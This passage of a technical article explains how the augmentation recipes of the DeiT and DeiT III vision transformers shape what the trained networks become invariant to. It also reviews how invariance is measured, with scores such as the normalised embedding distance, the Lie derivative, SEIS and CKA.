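# How data augmentation shapes what image transformers are invariant to

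## Image transformers and the augmentations used to train them

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that classifies a picture by cutting it into square patches and relating the patches to one another through attention, a mechanism borrowed from language processing. Data augmentation randomly changes each training picture every time the network receives it, for example by cropping, recolouring or blurring it, or by blending it with another. All image networks benefit from augmentation, but ViTs depend on it far more than convolutional networks do, at least when they are trained from random weights ("from scratch") on only about a million pictures.

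Augmentation enlarges a small dataset, and it also rewards a network for ignoring certain changes to an image. If the correct label is "goldfinch" whether the bird appears in yellow or in grey, the network is rewarded for ignoring colour. Keeping the same label when the bird fills the frame and when it sits in a corner rewards it for ignoring size and position. Designers choose augmentations partly for this effect, but the only way to find out what a ViT has learned to ignore under a given set of augmentations is to measure it after training.

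### From patches to a label

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google introduced the ViT in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). The standard configuration cuts a 224 × 224 pixel colour image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, each 16 pixels on a side, which gives 196 patches of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers each. A single linear layer turns each patch into a vector (a "token"), and the network adds to each token a learned vector that depends only on the patch's place in the grid. One extra token, the class token, goes at the front of the sequence, so 197 tokens enter the first layer.

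Each layer then does two things. First comes attention. Every token $i$ produces three vectors through learned linear maps: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The new content of token $i$ is a weighted average over all tokens,

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors and the softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. Any patch can therefore draw on any other patch, however far away, and the content of the patches determines how much. Several of these operations ("heads") run side by side. Second, a small two-layer network processes each token on its own. ViT-B, the "base" size with 86 million parameters, repeats the pair 12 times, and at the end a linear classifier converts the class token into one score per category. The other sizes that matter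 here are ViT-S (22 million parameters), ViT-L (307 million) and ViT-H (632 million). A suffix such as /16 gives the patch size.

Each layer of a convolutional network slides a small filter across the picture and uses the same weights at every position. This builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels matter most to each other and that a pattern counts as the same pattern wherever it occurs. When the picture shifts, the layer's output shifts with it, a property called translation equivariance. A ViT has very little of this built-in structure. Only its per-token networks are local and treat all positions alike, while attention spans the whole picture from the first layer. Before training, its position vectors carry no information about which patches are neighbours, such as that patch 1 is beside patch 2 and above patch 15. The network has to learn the geometry of pictures from examples.

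### Why the first ViTs lagged on a million pictures

Nearly all the evidence on this subject comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. ImageNet-1k has 1,281,167 training pictures in 1,000 categories and a validation set of 50,000. ImageNet-21k, which contains ImageNet-1k, has about 14 million pictures in some 21,000 categories. Researchers mostly use it for pretraining, a first round of training before the network is trained on the dataset of interest. ImageNet-V2 is a separately collected test set for the same 1,000 categories as ImageNet-1k. Researchers use it to check training recipes whose designers may have tuned them, knowingly or not, to the validation pictures. The usual score on all of these datasets is top-1 accuracy, the share of test pictures for which the network gives the correct category the highest score.

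Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViTs trained only on ImageNet-1k scored a few points below convolutional networks of comparable size. ViT-L/16 reached 76.5%, below the much smaller ViT-B/16 at 77.9%, a sign of overfitting. More data reversed this pattern. ViT-L/16 reached 85.3% on ImageNet-1k after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, and 87.8% after pretraining on Google's private JFT-300M (about 300 million pictures). In a more controlled test, they trained on random subsets of JFT with no extra regularisation. ViT-B/32 did much worse than ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network that needs similar compute, on 9 million pictures, but better on 90 million or more. They concluded that the assumptions built into convolutional networks are useful when data is scarce, and that with enough data a network can learn the relevant patterns itself.

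A few months later, Touvron, Cord and colleagues at Facebook AI (2020) showed in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* that a million images were enough to train an image transformer well. They kept the ViT-B architecture and replaced the training recipe. Their model, DeiT-B, reached 81.8% accuracy at 224 pixels and 83.1% after fine-tuning at 384 pixels, where the original ViT-B/16 had scored 77.9%. Both DeiT-B figures come from training on labels alone, and distillation, in which a second network acts as teacher, raised them further. On ImageNet-V2, DeiT-B scored 71.5%, against 63.3% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

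The most visible change in DeiT was its heavy use of augmentation: RandAugment, Mixup, CutMix and random erasing, none of which were in the original ViT recipe for ImageNet-1k. When Touvron and colleagues removed RandAugment, DeiT-B's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 79.6%. When they removed Mixup and CutMix instead, it fell to 75.8%, below the original ViT's accuracy.

These ablations need careful interpretation because DeiT also cut the weight decay from 0.3 to 0.05 and added stochastic depth (skipping layers at random during training) and repeated augmentation (using several differently augmented copies of each image within an epoch). Removing repeated augmentation alone lowered accuracy by 5.3 points. Accuracy fell to 4.3% without random erasing and 3.4% without stochastic depth, which means that training failed. The 77-point drop therefore doesn't measure how much random erasing contributes.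 Touvron and colleagues kept every other setting fixed and suggest that those settings may not have suited the altered recipe. The tests do show that the recipe works as a whole and needs strong augmentation.

The standard explanation for why image transformers need heavy augmentation is that it makes up for the convolutional assumptions they lack. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) give this explanation in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, when they describe the DeiT recipe as the canonical one for ViTs. It is surely part of the reason, since random crops show the network the same object in many places. But it can't be the whole reason, because RandAugment sometimes turns a photograph into its negative, and no convolutional network has a built-in tolerance for negatives. At least some of the benefit probably comes from making a million pictures harder to memorise,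 as another result in the same paper suggests. Debenedetti and colleagues trained XCiT-N12, a small ViT variant, on 100 ImageNet categories with adversarial training, in which every training picture carries a perturbation computed to fool the network. Dropping all the heavy augmentation raised accuracy under attack by 3.84 points over the canonical recipe, even though the architecture still lacked the convolutional assumptions. They guess that adversarial training already regularises the network strongly enough.

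### The augmentations, one by one

Most of the details below come from code because the papers leave out several numbers that matter. DeiT uses timm, Ross Wightman's open-source library of image models. *Transforms Factory* (Wightman, 2020) crops each image, flips it, recolours or distorts it, and then erases part of it. Pairs of images are mixed after the batch is complete.

Random resized crop (RRC) picks an area between 8% and 100% of the picture and an aspect ratio between 3:4 and 4:3, cuts out a rectangle with that area and shape at a random position, and resizes it to 224 × 224. The average crop covers roughly half the picture. A square crop covering 8% of a square picture has sides 28% as long as the picture's, so its contents appear about three and a half times larger than if the whole picture had been resized. The crop may miss the labeled object entirely. Simple random crop, a gentler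 alternative, resizes the picture so that its shorter side matches the target size, pads the edges by 4 pixels, and takes a full-height square at a random horizontal position.

The horizontal flip mirrors the image with probability 0.5. Colour jitter multiplies brightness, contrast and saturation by three independent random factors and leaves hue unchanged. At a setting of 0.3, each factor lies between 0.7 and 1.3.

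The published version of RandAugment, as described in NVIDIA's *RandAugment* documentation, has two parameters, the number *n* of randomly chosen operations applied to each image and the magnitude *m* they all share. The timm version differs. According to the code in Wightman (2019), *AutoAugment, RandAugment, AugMix, and 3-Augment for PyTorch*, it draws two operations with replacement from a list of 15 and applies each with probability 0.5. DeiT's setting is "9/0.5", where 9 is the magnitude on a scale of 10 and 0.5 is the standard deviation of random noise added to the magnitude, not the probability of applying an operation. Wightman describes the noise in a comment as his own hack.

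Five of the 15 operations move pixels around. At magnitude 9 they rotate the picture by 27 degrees, shear it horizontally or vertically by a factor of 0.27, or shift it sideways or up and down by about 40% of its size, in a random direction each time, and fill the gap with a flat colour. The other ten leave the geometry alone and change pixel values:

- Autocontrast stretches the tones to the full range, equalise flattens their distribution, and invert produces the negative. The magnitude has no effect on these.
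- Colour, contrast, brightness and sharpness each multiply the property in question by about 0.19 or about 1.81, with equal chances. A colour factor of 0.19 leaves a picture nearly grey.
- Posterise keeps one bit per colour channel, which leaves at most eight colours in the whole picture.
- Solarise inverts every pixel value at or above a threshold. At magnitude 9 the threshold is 26 on the scale from 0 to 255, so almost everything except near-black flips. A sister operation, solarise-add, brightens the dark half of the scale by 99.

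In *DeiT III*, Touvron, Cord and Jégou (2022) proposed 3-Augment as a much simpler replacement for RandAugment. They argued that RandAugment's designers had tuned it for convolutional networks, whose built-in assumptions are quite different from those of transformers. 3-Augment's grayscale operation removes colour and copies the result into all three channels. Its solarisation uses a threshold of 128, which inverts the bright half of the scale and leaves the dark half unchanged. Its Gaussian blur smooths the picture with a radius drawn between 0.1 and 2 pixels. The official implementation, Meta's *augment.py*, applies one of the three, chosen with equal probability, to every image, and then applies colour jitter.

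Random erasing replaces a rectangle covering between 2% and a third of the image with random noise. DeiT's training recipe applies it with probability 0.25.

Mixup and CutMix combine two pictures and their labels. Mixup draws a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and averages pixel by pixel:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_a + (1-\lambda)x_b, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_a + (1-\lambda)y_b.$$

With $\lambda = 0.7$, Mixup blends a goldfinch and a teapot into a goldfinch with a faint teapot over it, and the target is 70% goldfinch and 30% teapot. CutMix mixes the labels the same way, but it replaces a rectangle covering a share $1-\lambda$ of the first picture with the matching rectangle of the second. If the rectangle runs over the edge, the code recomputes $\lambda$ from the area actually replaced. Both methods draw $\lambda$ from a Beta($\alpha$, $\alpha$) distribution. CutMix's $\alpha = 1.0$ makes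 all values equally likely, while Mixup's $\alpha = 0.8$ slightly favours values near 0 and 1, so one picture tends to dominate.

The values 0.8 and 1.0 in the DeiT paper's hyperparameter table are the alphas of Mixup and CutMix, although the table labels them "prob." In TensorFlow's version of timm's mixing code, which has the same defaults, the documented probability of mixing is 1.0, and the probability of choosing CutMix over Mixup is 0.5. Every batch is therefore mixed, with Mixup applied to about half of the batches and CutMix to the rest.

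### Two regimes side by side

An augmentation regime is the set of augmentations in a recipe, with their probabilities and strengths. The two regimes that recur in the literature on ViTs trained from scratch are DeiT's and DeiT III's. The table follows Touvron and colleagues' DeiT III comparison, with the number of epochs added.

| Setting | DeiT (2020) | DeiT III (2022), ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|
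| Random resized crop | yes | yes |
| Horizontal flip | yes | yes |
| RandAugment | magnitude 9, noise 0.5 | none |
| 3-Augment | none | yes |
| Colour jitter | none | 0.3 |
| Mixup alpha | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| CutMix alpha | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Random erasing | probability 0.25 | none |
| Repeated augmentation | yes | yes |
| Stochastic depth | yes | yes |
| LayerScale | no | yes |
| Label smoothing | 0.1 | none |
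| Loss | cross-entropy | binary cross-entropy |
| Optimiser | AdamW | LAMB |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Weight decay | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Epochs | 300 | 400 |
| Crop ratio at test time | 0.875 | 1.0 |

LayerScale multiplies each layer's output by learned factors, which helps large models train. Binary cross-entropy treats each of the 1,000 categories as a separate yes-or-no question, whereas ordinary cross-entropy requires the probabilities of all the categories to add up to 100%.

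The upper half of the table lists the augmentations themselves. DeiT III replaces DeiT's RandAugment with 3-Augment, adds colour jitter and drops random erasing, but keeps cropping, flipping and mixing. The lower half of the table also differs in nearly every row, so comparing the accuracy of published DeiT and DeiT III models does not isolate the effect of replacing RandAugment with 3-Augment. The same applies to comparing what the two models are invariant to.

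For pretraining on ImageNet-21k, DeiT III keeps 3-Augment, colour jitter and CutMix but drops Mixup and replaces RRC with the simple crop. Touvron and colleagues reason that a network trained on ten times as many images is less likely to overfit and gains more from crops that still contain the object.

### One photograph through both regimes

Data augmentation affects how often an image transformer sees a training image, such as an ImageNet-1k photograph of a goldfinch, with its original colours and sharpness.

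Both regimes start with the same crop and flip. An 8% crop of this photograph is about 122 pixels on a side and must be enlarged 1.8 times to fill the input, which softens it slightly. A crop of average size is about 318 pixels on a side and must be shrunk. Both regimes share this resampling, so we count only deliberate changes.

With DeiT's settings, timm now draws two RandAugment operations per image. Each draw has a 10/15 chance of picking one of the ten operations that change pixel values, and timm applies the operation with probability 1/2, so each draw alters colour or sharpness with probability 1/3. The chance that neither draw does so is (2/3)² = 4/9, or 44%. The true figure is slightly higher, because autocontrast does nothing to an image that already uses the full range of tones. Colour jitter doesn't affect the figure, because timm turns it off whenever RandAugment is on. If timm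 applied every operation it drew, as in the published scheme, the figure would be (1/3)², or 11%, a quarter as high. The DeiT paper doesn't mention that timm skips each drawn operation with probability 1/2.

Next, Mixup blends the goldfinch with another picture in half the batches, which changes the colour of practically every pixel. In the other half, CutMix pastes a rectangle over part of it. The photograph therefore keeps its natural colour and sharpness outside the covered areas in 4/9 × 1/2 = 2/9 of cases, or 22%. In a quarter of those, random erasing has also replaced a block with noise, so the CutMix rectangle is the only damage in 1/6 of all cases. Over DeiT's 300 epochs, the network receives the photograph about 300 times. About 67 of those showings keep the natural colour and sharpness in the uncovered part, and about 50 of the 67 have no noise block.

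DeiT III always applies greyscale, solarisation or blur, and adds colour jitter, so none of a photograph's 400 or so showings is untouched. About 133 are grey, 133 solarised and 133 blurred. A blur with a radius near 0.1 pixels is invisible, however, and the jitter factors can all fall close to 1, so a goldfinch photograph can occasionally appear nearly untouched. If "nearly untouched" means a blur radius under 0.5 pixels and all three jitter factors within 5% of 1, an arbitrary but generous cut-off, the chance is about 3 in 10,000 per showing. At that rate, most photographs will never appear nearly untouched in 400 showings, even before mixing.

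The same arithmetic gives the frequency of each kind of change, per showing and before mixing:

| What happens to the photograph | DeiT | DeiT III |
|---|---|---|
| No deliberate change of colour or sharpness | 44% | 0% |
| Loses all or most of its colour | 3% | 33% |
| Tones inverted, in part or throughout | 13% | 33% |
| Softened or blurred | 3% | 33% |
| Rotated, sheared or shifted | 31% | 0% |
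| Block of noise | 25% | 0% |

DeiT and DeiT III augment images strongly in different ways. DeiT III removes colour about ten times as often as DeiT but never rotates images. DeiT leaves natural colour in place nearly half the time, but its changes can be severe, such as posterising an image to eight colours, inverting it almost completely, or shifting a bird 40% of the way out of the frame. If networks simply learned the invariances their augmentations train for, a DeiT III model would be nearly invariant to colour and would handle tilted images no better than an unaugmented model, and a DeiT model would show roughly the reverse.

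Touvron and colleagues include grayscale because, they write, it "favors color invariance" and shifts attention to shape. They don't present this as a finding about the trained network. Training with grayscale images doesn't guarantee colour invariance, since a ViT could learn one set of cues for yellow goldfinches and another for grey ones, label both "goldfinch", and still use colour whenever it is present.

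## What invariance is and how it is measured

A ViT may label both the yellow and the grey goldfinch correctly but still process the two pictures very differently. Accuracy alone can't show whether the model is invariant, because invariance concerns how it processes the pictures.

### Definitions

A network $f$ is invariant to a transformation $T$ if transforming the input leaves the output unchanged, so that $f(Tx) = f(x)$ for every image $x$. The output can be the class scores or a vector from inside the network, usually the one the classifier receives (the "embedding"). A network can be invariant at one but not the other.

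Equivariance is more general. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, define it for a group of transformations, a set such as the rotations in which any two members combine into a third and every member has an inverse. The network is equivariant if, for every member $g$ and every picture $x$,

$$f(T_g x) = T'_g f(x),$$

where $T_g$ acts on the picture and $T'_g$ on the output. Invariance is the special case in which $T'_g$ does nothing. If a photograph shifts 16 pixels to the right, exactly one patch, the content of each patch moves one place along the grid. A layer whose tokens also move one place along, and otherwise stay the same, is equivariant to that shift. If the class token doesn't change at all, the class token is invariant to it.

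Many of the augmentations in the DeiT and DeiT III recipes have no inverse, so they don't fit the group definition, but invariance to them still has a clear meaning. Greyscale discards colour, a crop discards everything outside the frame, and solarisation with a threshold of 128 maps pixel values of 200 and 55 both to 55.

Robustness, by contrast, concerns accuracy. Suppose the network gives the yellow goldfinch a 90% probability of being a goldfinch and the grey copy 60%. It classifies both correctly, so it is robust to greyscale on this picture, but it isn't invariant because its output changed considerably. A network can also be perfectly invariant without being useful, for example if it gives every picture a 100% probability of being a teapot.

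Feature reliance is about which information in the picture the accuracy depends on. An accuracy test on grey pictures would not expose a network that still uses colour whenever it is present. A picture of a goldfinch coloured blue might, and the cue-conflict and suppression tests covered in a later section use this idea. If the class scores were exactly invariant to greyscale, accuracy could not fall on grey pictures and colour could not contribute to any answer. But the scores can still change with colour when accuracy on grey pictures does not fall, or when colour does not change any answer.

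### The normalised score

To test invariance, one can run a picture and its transformed copy through the network and measure the distance $d$ between the two embeddings. Taken alone, $d$ means little, because networks differ in how widely they spread their embeddings. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, therefore compare it with a baseline $b$, the distance between unrelated pictures:

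$$\mathrm{Inv} = \frac{b - d}{b}.$$

Distance between embeddings is measured as cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. A score of 1 means that the embedding of the transformed image is at zero distance from that of the original. A score of 0 means that it is as far from the original as the embedding of an unrelated image would be, and the score can go below 0.

Suppose one network has $d = 0.2$ and $b = 0.8$, so its score is $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$. A second network has $d = 0.1$ and $b = 0.15$, so its score is $0.05/0.15 = 0.33$. The second network scores lower even though its raw distance is half as large, because its embeddings all lie in a narrow cone, where even unrelated images are close together. In the second network, the transformation moves an image's embedding by two-thirds of the distance between unrelated images, compared with a quarter in the first.

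Bouchacourt and colleagues compute the baseline $b$ between one picture and the transformed copy of another. This matters for severe transformations such as strong darkening, which makes all pictures look alike. A baseline from untransformed pictures would then overstate the model's invariance.

Other papers use similar scores. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi, 2024) reports the ratio of the two distances, using straight-line distance instead of the angle, so a "sensitivity" of 0.25 corresponds to an invariance of 0.75. *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) measures the output instead, averaging the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class probabilities for a picture and for its transformed copy. This divergence is 0 for a fully invariant classifier. For the goldfinch whose probability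 drops from 90% to 60%, it is about 0.23 if all the remaining probability is on one other category.

### The Lie derivative

Gruver and colleagues measure how the output starts to change when the picture begins to move. Let $T_t$ shift the picture by a distance $t$, which can be any fraction of a pixel. The Lie derivative is

$$\mathcal{L}f(x) = \left.\frac{d}{dt}\right|_{t=0} T'_{-t}\, f(T_t x).$$

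To compute the Lie derivative, one shifts the picture slightly, runs the network, undoes the shift on the output, and takes the rate of change at zero shift. If the output is a list of class scores, there is nothing to undo, and the Lie derivative is the rate at which the scores change as the picture shifts. The local equivariance error, or LEE, is the squared length of the Lie derivative, averaged over many pictures and divided by the number of outputs. The same method works for small rotations and changes of scale. The chain rule also splits the total error into contributions from each layer, each multiplied by how much the later layers amplify it.

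Tests use such tiny shifts to detect aliasing, the error that arises when a grid is too coarse for the pattern on it. For example, stripes with nine cycles across ten sample points give the same values as stripes with one cycle running the other way, so when the fine stripes move right, the apparent coarse stripe moves left. Subsampling and the nonlinear functions inside a network both cause aliasing. Gruver and colleagues object that tests which shift pictures by whole pixels, including the score of Bouchacourt and colleagues, completely fail to detect it.

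The Lie derivative is local. Gruver and colleagues call it a proxy for full equivariance, but the augmentations discussed here are much larger than the changes it measures. RandAugment at DeiT's setting moves an image by about 40% of its width, some 90 pixels, while LEE measures the effect of the first fraction of a pixel. A horizontal flip has no small version, so the Lie derivative cannot measure invariance to it.

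### Information lost or information rearranged

A low invariance score can mean either that the network lost track of the object or that it kept all the information but arranged it differently. A filter that detects brightness changes from left to right is an example of the second case, because rotating the picture by 180° reverses the sign of the filter's response. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) measured how well the response before a rotation determines the response after it. On very small binary images, the normalised mutual information between the two responses was exactly 1 for a 180° rotation and 0.195 for a 90° rotation. Yet directly comparing the responses before and after the 180° rotation would show a large difference.

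Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, built a pair of scores to separate the two causes. The name stands for subspace-based equivariance and invariance scores. They arrange a layer's activations in a table with one row for each position in the picture (for a ViT, each patch) and one column for each channel of each picture. A second table holds the activations for the transformed copies. A singular value decomposition then reduces each table to the spatial patterns that account for 99% of its variance. Finally, canonical correlation analysis finds pairs of weightings, $w_i$ for the patterns in the first table and $v_i$ for those in the second, that make the two weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible. With $\rho_i$ for the correlation of pair $i$ and $r$ for the number of pairs, the scores are

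$$S_{\text{equiv}} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_i \rho_i, \qquad S_{\text{inv}} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_i \rho_i\,\bigl|\cos(w_i, v_i)\bigr|.$$

The equivariance score is high whenever some linear rearrangement recovers the original information. The invariance score is high only if nearly the same weighting works before and after the transformation. To check this, Lin and colleagues applied known changes directly to the activations of one convolutional layer. With no change, both scores were close to 1. Shifts, rotations and rescalings kept the equivariance score above 0.85, but the invariance score fell sharply. Random activations scored near 0 on both.

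When Lin and colleagues apply SEIS to ViTs, they leave out the class token because it does not correspond to any region of the image. But the standard ViT's classifier receives only the class token, so a low SEIS invariance score describes the patch tokens and does not show how stable the class token is.

Schlesinger and colleagues tested SEIS and LEE on networks that are equivariant by construction and found failures in both. SEIS missed the equivariance when rotating the input also mixed the channels, and LEE did worse. The table gives the results for small networks that process sets of points in the plane. A lower number should mean that the network is closer to equivariant.

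| Network | LEE | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant by construction | 0.9999 | 0.0000 |
| Ordinary, trained with rotations | 0.3702 | 0.0087 |
| Ordinary, trained without rotations | 0.6413 | 0.0425 |
| Ordinary, untrained | 0.2518 | 0.4601 |

LEE ranks the exactly equivariant network last because its features rotate with the input, and the version of LEE in this test assumes they stay fixed. It ranks the untrained network first because that network hardly responds to its input, which is the same problem as the collapsed representation in the worked example.

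The last column is their alternative, based on centred kernel alignment (CKA). It takes a batch of pictures, computes how similar each pair's features are, does the same for the transformed copies, and compares the two sets of similarities. Rotating all the features together leaves every similarity unchanged, so nobody has to specify in advance how the features should move. A CKA of 1 is necessary for this kind of equivariance but doesn't prove it. Because such rotations don't change CKA, it can't show invariance either.

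### The argument from augmentation to invariance

Speicher and colleagues give the usual reasoning, which is that models trained on pictures with random transformations "have to become invariant to them in order to minimize their loss". The full argument has four premises.

1. The transformed picture keeps its label.
2. Minimising the loss over all the transformed versions makes the network's outputs for them agree.
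3. The agreement carries over to pictures and classes that the network did not train on.
4. The agreement holds in the internal representation as well as in the output.

The argument doesn't cover Mixup and CutMix, which change the label on purpose.

### Crops that miss the object

For a square picture and square crops from the default range of sizes, a random resized crop has about a 9% chance of missing the exact centre of the picture and about a 31% chance of missing a point a quarter of the way in from the top and left edges. If a small goldfinch is centred on that second point, nearly a third of the crops cut off at least half of it, and many of those contain only foliage but are still labelled "goldfinch". From such crops, the network learns that foliage predicts goldfinches, which is a fact about the dataset and has little to do with invariance to cropping.

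Exact invariance would also make some different images indistinguishable. *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance* (2025) describes "collisions", in which augmentation can turn two different pictures into the same picture, so exact invariance forces their embeddings to be equal. For example, a small corner crop from a catalogue photograph of a teapot on a plain white background is the same white square as one from a similar photograph of a stapler. A network exactly invariant to cropping would have to give both photographs and the white square the same embedding, so it could not tell the teapot from the stapler. Labelling them correctly therefore requires some sensitivity to cropping.

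*Learning to Transform for Generalizable Instance-wise Invariance* (2023) stresses that how much invariance a label permits also varies from image to image. A handwritten 6 is still a 6 when tilted 20 degrees but becomes a 9 when rotated 180 degrees. Each of the two augmentation regimes, however, applies a single distribution of transformations to all thousand ImageNet categories.

### What the loss scores

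If the loss reached its minimum on every version of every picture, the outputs for all versions of a picture would equal the same target. Above that minimum, the outputs can differ. The cross-entropy loss on one picture is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. If the network gives 90% for the yellow goldfinch and 60% for the grey one, the average loss is 0.308. A network that gives 73.5% for both has the same average loss, and its outputs agree. The loss does put some pressure on the outputs to agree, because the logarithm is curved: 75% for both versions, the same average probability as 90% and 60%, gives a lower loss of 0.288. But a network can also lower its loss by getting better at the yellow version alone. Some crops also contain no bird, so a network could reach the minimum only by memorising the foliage in them.

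Augmentation turns each version of an input into a separate training example, and no term in the loss compares one version with another, so any invariance is a by-product. *PICA-WAM* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about robot controllers, and it applies equally to classifiers.

Training samples only part of the space of transformations, which *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) counts as a source of approximation error. In DeiT's recipe, the network receives each photograph about 300 times. The two RandAugment draws alone allow 15 × 15 = 225 ordered pairs of operations, and variations in direction, magnitude, crop and mixing partner multiply that number.

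Networks often gain considerable invariance as a by-product of training on transformed images. Speicher and colleagues pasted photographs of objects onto nature scenes at 32 × 32 pixels and trained a separate ResNet-18 for each of 18 transformations, including translation, rotation, greyscale, posterising, inversion and blur. On the training objects, the embedding's average sensitivity to a transformation was 0.14 in networks trained on that transformation and 0.39 in networks trained on none, so training removed most of the sensitivity but not all of it.

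### New images and new classes

The evidence on whether a learned invariance carries over is mixed, and the two most careful experiments seem at first to contradict each other.

Zhou and colleagues used Kuzushiji-49, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. They built training sets of 7,864 pictures, with 4,828 in the largest class and 5 in the smallest. In one version they rotated every picture by a random angle, in another they varied the background intensity, and in a third they thickened or thinned the strokes. They transformed each picture only once, so the variation was part of the data, unlike augmentation that changes at every showing. Rotation means the same thing for every character, so a network could have learned to ignore the angle from the large classes and applied this to the small ones, but the convolutional networks they trained mostly did not. Their output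 changed more under the transformation for smaller classes, and showing the small classes more often reduced the problem without removing it. The trend persisted when every class had the same number of original characters and only the number of transformed copies differed, which points to the variety of transformations seen within each class as the main cause.

Speicher and colleagues tested their networks on images unlike those in the training set and got more encouraging results. The numbers are average sensitivities, where lower means more invariant.

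| Test pictures | Trained on the transformation | Trained with no transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Training objects | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| New objects | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Random pixel patterns | 0.57 | 0.68 |

The invariance transfers almost fully to new objects. On real photographs from the CIFAR datasets, two standard collections of tiny images, only a modest advantage remains, with a spread of about 0.2 around each average.

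Differences between the experiments probably explain the disagreement. Speicher and colleagues measured the embedding, using objects that were not in the training set. Zhou and colleagues measured the class probabilities for rare classes that were in the training set. If a network has five examples of a character, each at a different angle, it can lower its loss by associating the character with those angles, and nothing in the training set corrects this. The network can't learn such an association for a class that was absent from training.

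Other results are more encouraging. Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2023) report in *Domain Generalization In Robust Invariant Representation* that invariance learned without labels in one domain holds up in unseen ones. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) describes plain transformers trained with augmentations that included rotations and reflections of three-dimensional shapes. Their equivariance error was mostly low both inside and outside the training distribution.

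The failure that Zhou and colleagues found is a limited concern for a ViT trained on ImageNet-1k, because the categories are close to equal in size and augmentation applies the same transformations to all of them. It becomes a real concern when somebody reuses the network on a dataset with many rare categories, or expects it to ignore a kind of variation that the augmentations don't supply, such as a change of background.

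### Inside the network

The step from the output to the internal representation fails as a matter of logic. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, gives a short proof. Write the network as $f(x) = c(h(x))$, where $h$ produces the embedding and $c$ is the classifier on top. Now append any extra quantity $q(x)$ to the embedding, and let the classifier ignore it:

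$$h^q(x) = (h(x),\, q(x)), \qquad c^q(u, v) = c(u).$$

The new network gives the same answer as the old one on every picture, so its accuracy and loss are also the same. But if $q$ records, say, whether the picture is grey, the new embedding is not invariant to greyscale even if the old one was. We therefore cannot distinguish the two cases from the networks' answers alone.

Sevetlidis also names an exception. If the classifier is one-to-one, meaning that different embeddings always yield different outputs, then the output is invariant exactly when the embedding is. ViT-B's classifier can be one-to-one because it maps an embedding of 768 numbers to 1,000 ImageNet-1k scores, whereas ViT-H's maps 1,280 numbers to 1,000 and must discard some directions. In real networks, however, the outputs for an image and its transformed version match only approximately, and even a one-to-one classifier can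 shrink differences along some directions to almost nothing. The exception also does not cover earlier layers.

There is thinner evidence on whether ordinary training produces such hidden differences. Sevetlidis trained ResNet-18 models, starting from ImageNet weights, to tell waterbirds from landbirds with five different training objectives, and matched them on validation performance. Test accuracy was between 87.7% and 89.0%. The distance between the embeddings of original and transformed pictures ranged from 0.278 to 0.444, but the spread across ten random seeds was about 0.1 for each objective, so the ranking is uncertain. The objectives differed far more clearly in effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions that the embeddings use, which was about 36 for ordinary training and about 2 for the two objectives that compress the embedding.

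The internal effect of augmentation therefore has to be measured in the features, and these measurements mostly show a partial gain. Lin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with and without small random rotations, shifts and rescalings. In the deepest layer, augmentation raised the SEIS invariance score from about 0.28 to 0.41 and the equivariance score from about 0.45 to 0.62. Schlesinger and colleagues compared convolutional networks, ViTs and simpler models on several tasks. Training with rotations brought the last layer closer to equivariance on most of them, with colouring greyscale images as the exception.

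The effect of augmentation can vary with depth. Zou and colleagues measured the sensitivity of each layer in a robot controller that predicts both future video and the robot's actions. They divided the change caused by a visual disturbance by the change caused by a real difference in the scene. Augmentation lowered this sensitivity in the middle layers of the video part but raised it in layers 21 to 25. Adding a loss term that explicitly matched the action features of disturbed and undisturbed views reduced sensitivity much further. At layer 8 of the action part, on types of disturbance absent from training, sensitivity was 0.486 without augmentation, 0.189 with it and 0.075 with the extra term. The increase in the later layers may not occur in an image classifier because, unlike a video predictor, a classifier does not need to keep track of appearance.

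Augmentation also changes how a network represents untransformed pictures. He, Williams and Harvey (2026), in *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, trained ResNet-18 and ViT models on CIFAR-10 under many augmentation settings. They compared the models' features on 10,000 clean test pictures, after aligning the networks to remove differences due only to rotation or rescaling of the feature space. Different augmentations shifted the arrangement of the clean pictures in different directions. For added noise, the shift was regular enough that a linear model could predict the strength of the noise used in training from the clean features alone. Weak augmentation shifted the arrangement about as much as changing the random seed did, and strong augmentation shifted it more. The invariance score compares each picture only with its own transformed copy and with unrelated pictures,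 so two networks can have the same score and still arrange the clean pictures differently.

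## How much invariance comes from cropping, from the data and from the architecture

If a ViT gives the same answer wherever a goldfinch appears in the image, the cause may be its architecture, the training photographs or the random crops. An untrained network shows the effect of the architecture. Training on unmodified photographs, which already contain goldfinches in many positions, adds the effect of the data, and training on cropped photographs adds the effect of augmentation. Bouchacourt and colleagues ran most of this comparison on ImageNet, using the normalised score described in the previous section.

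### Untrained, trained and augmented networks

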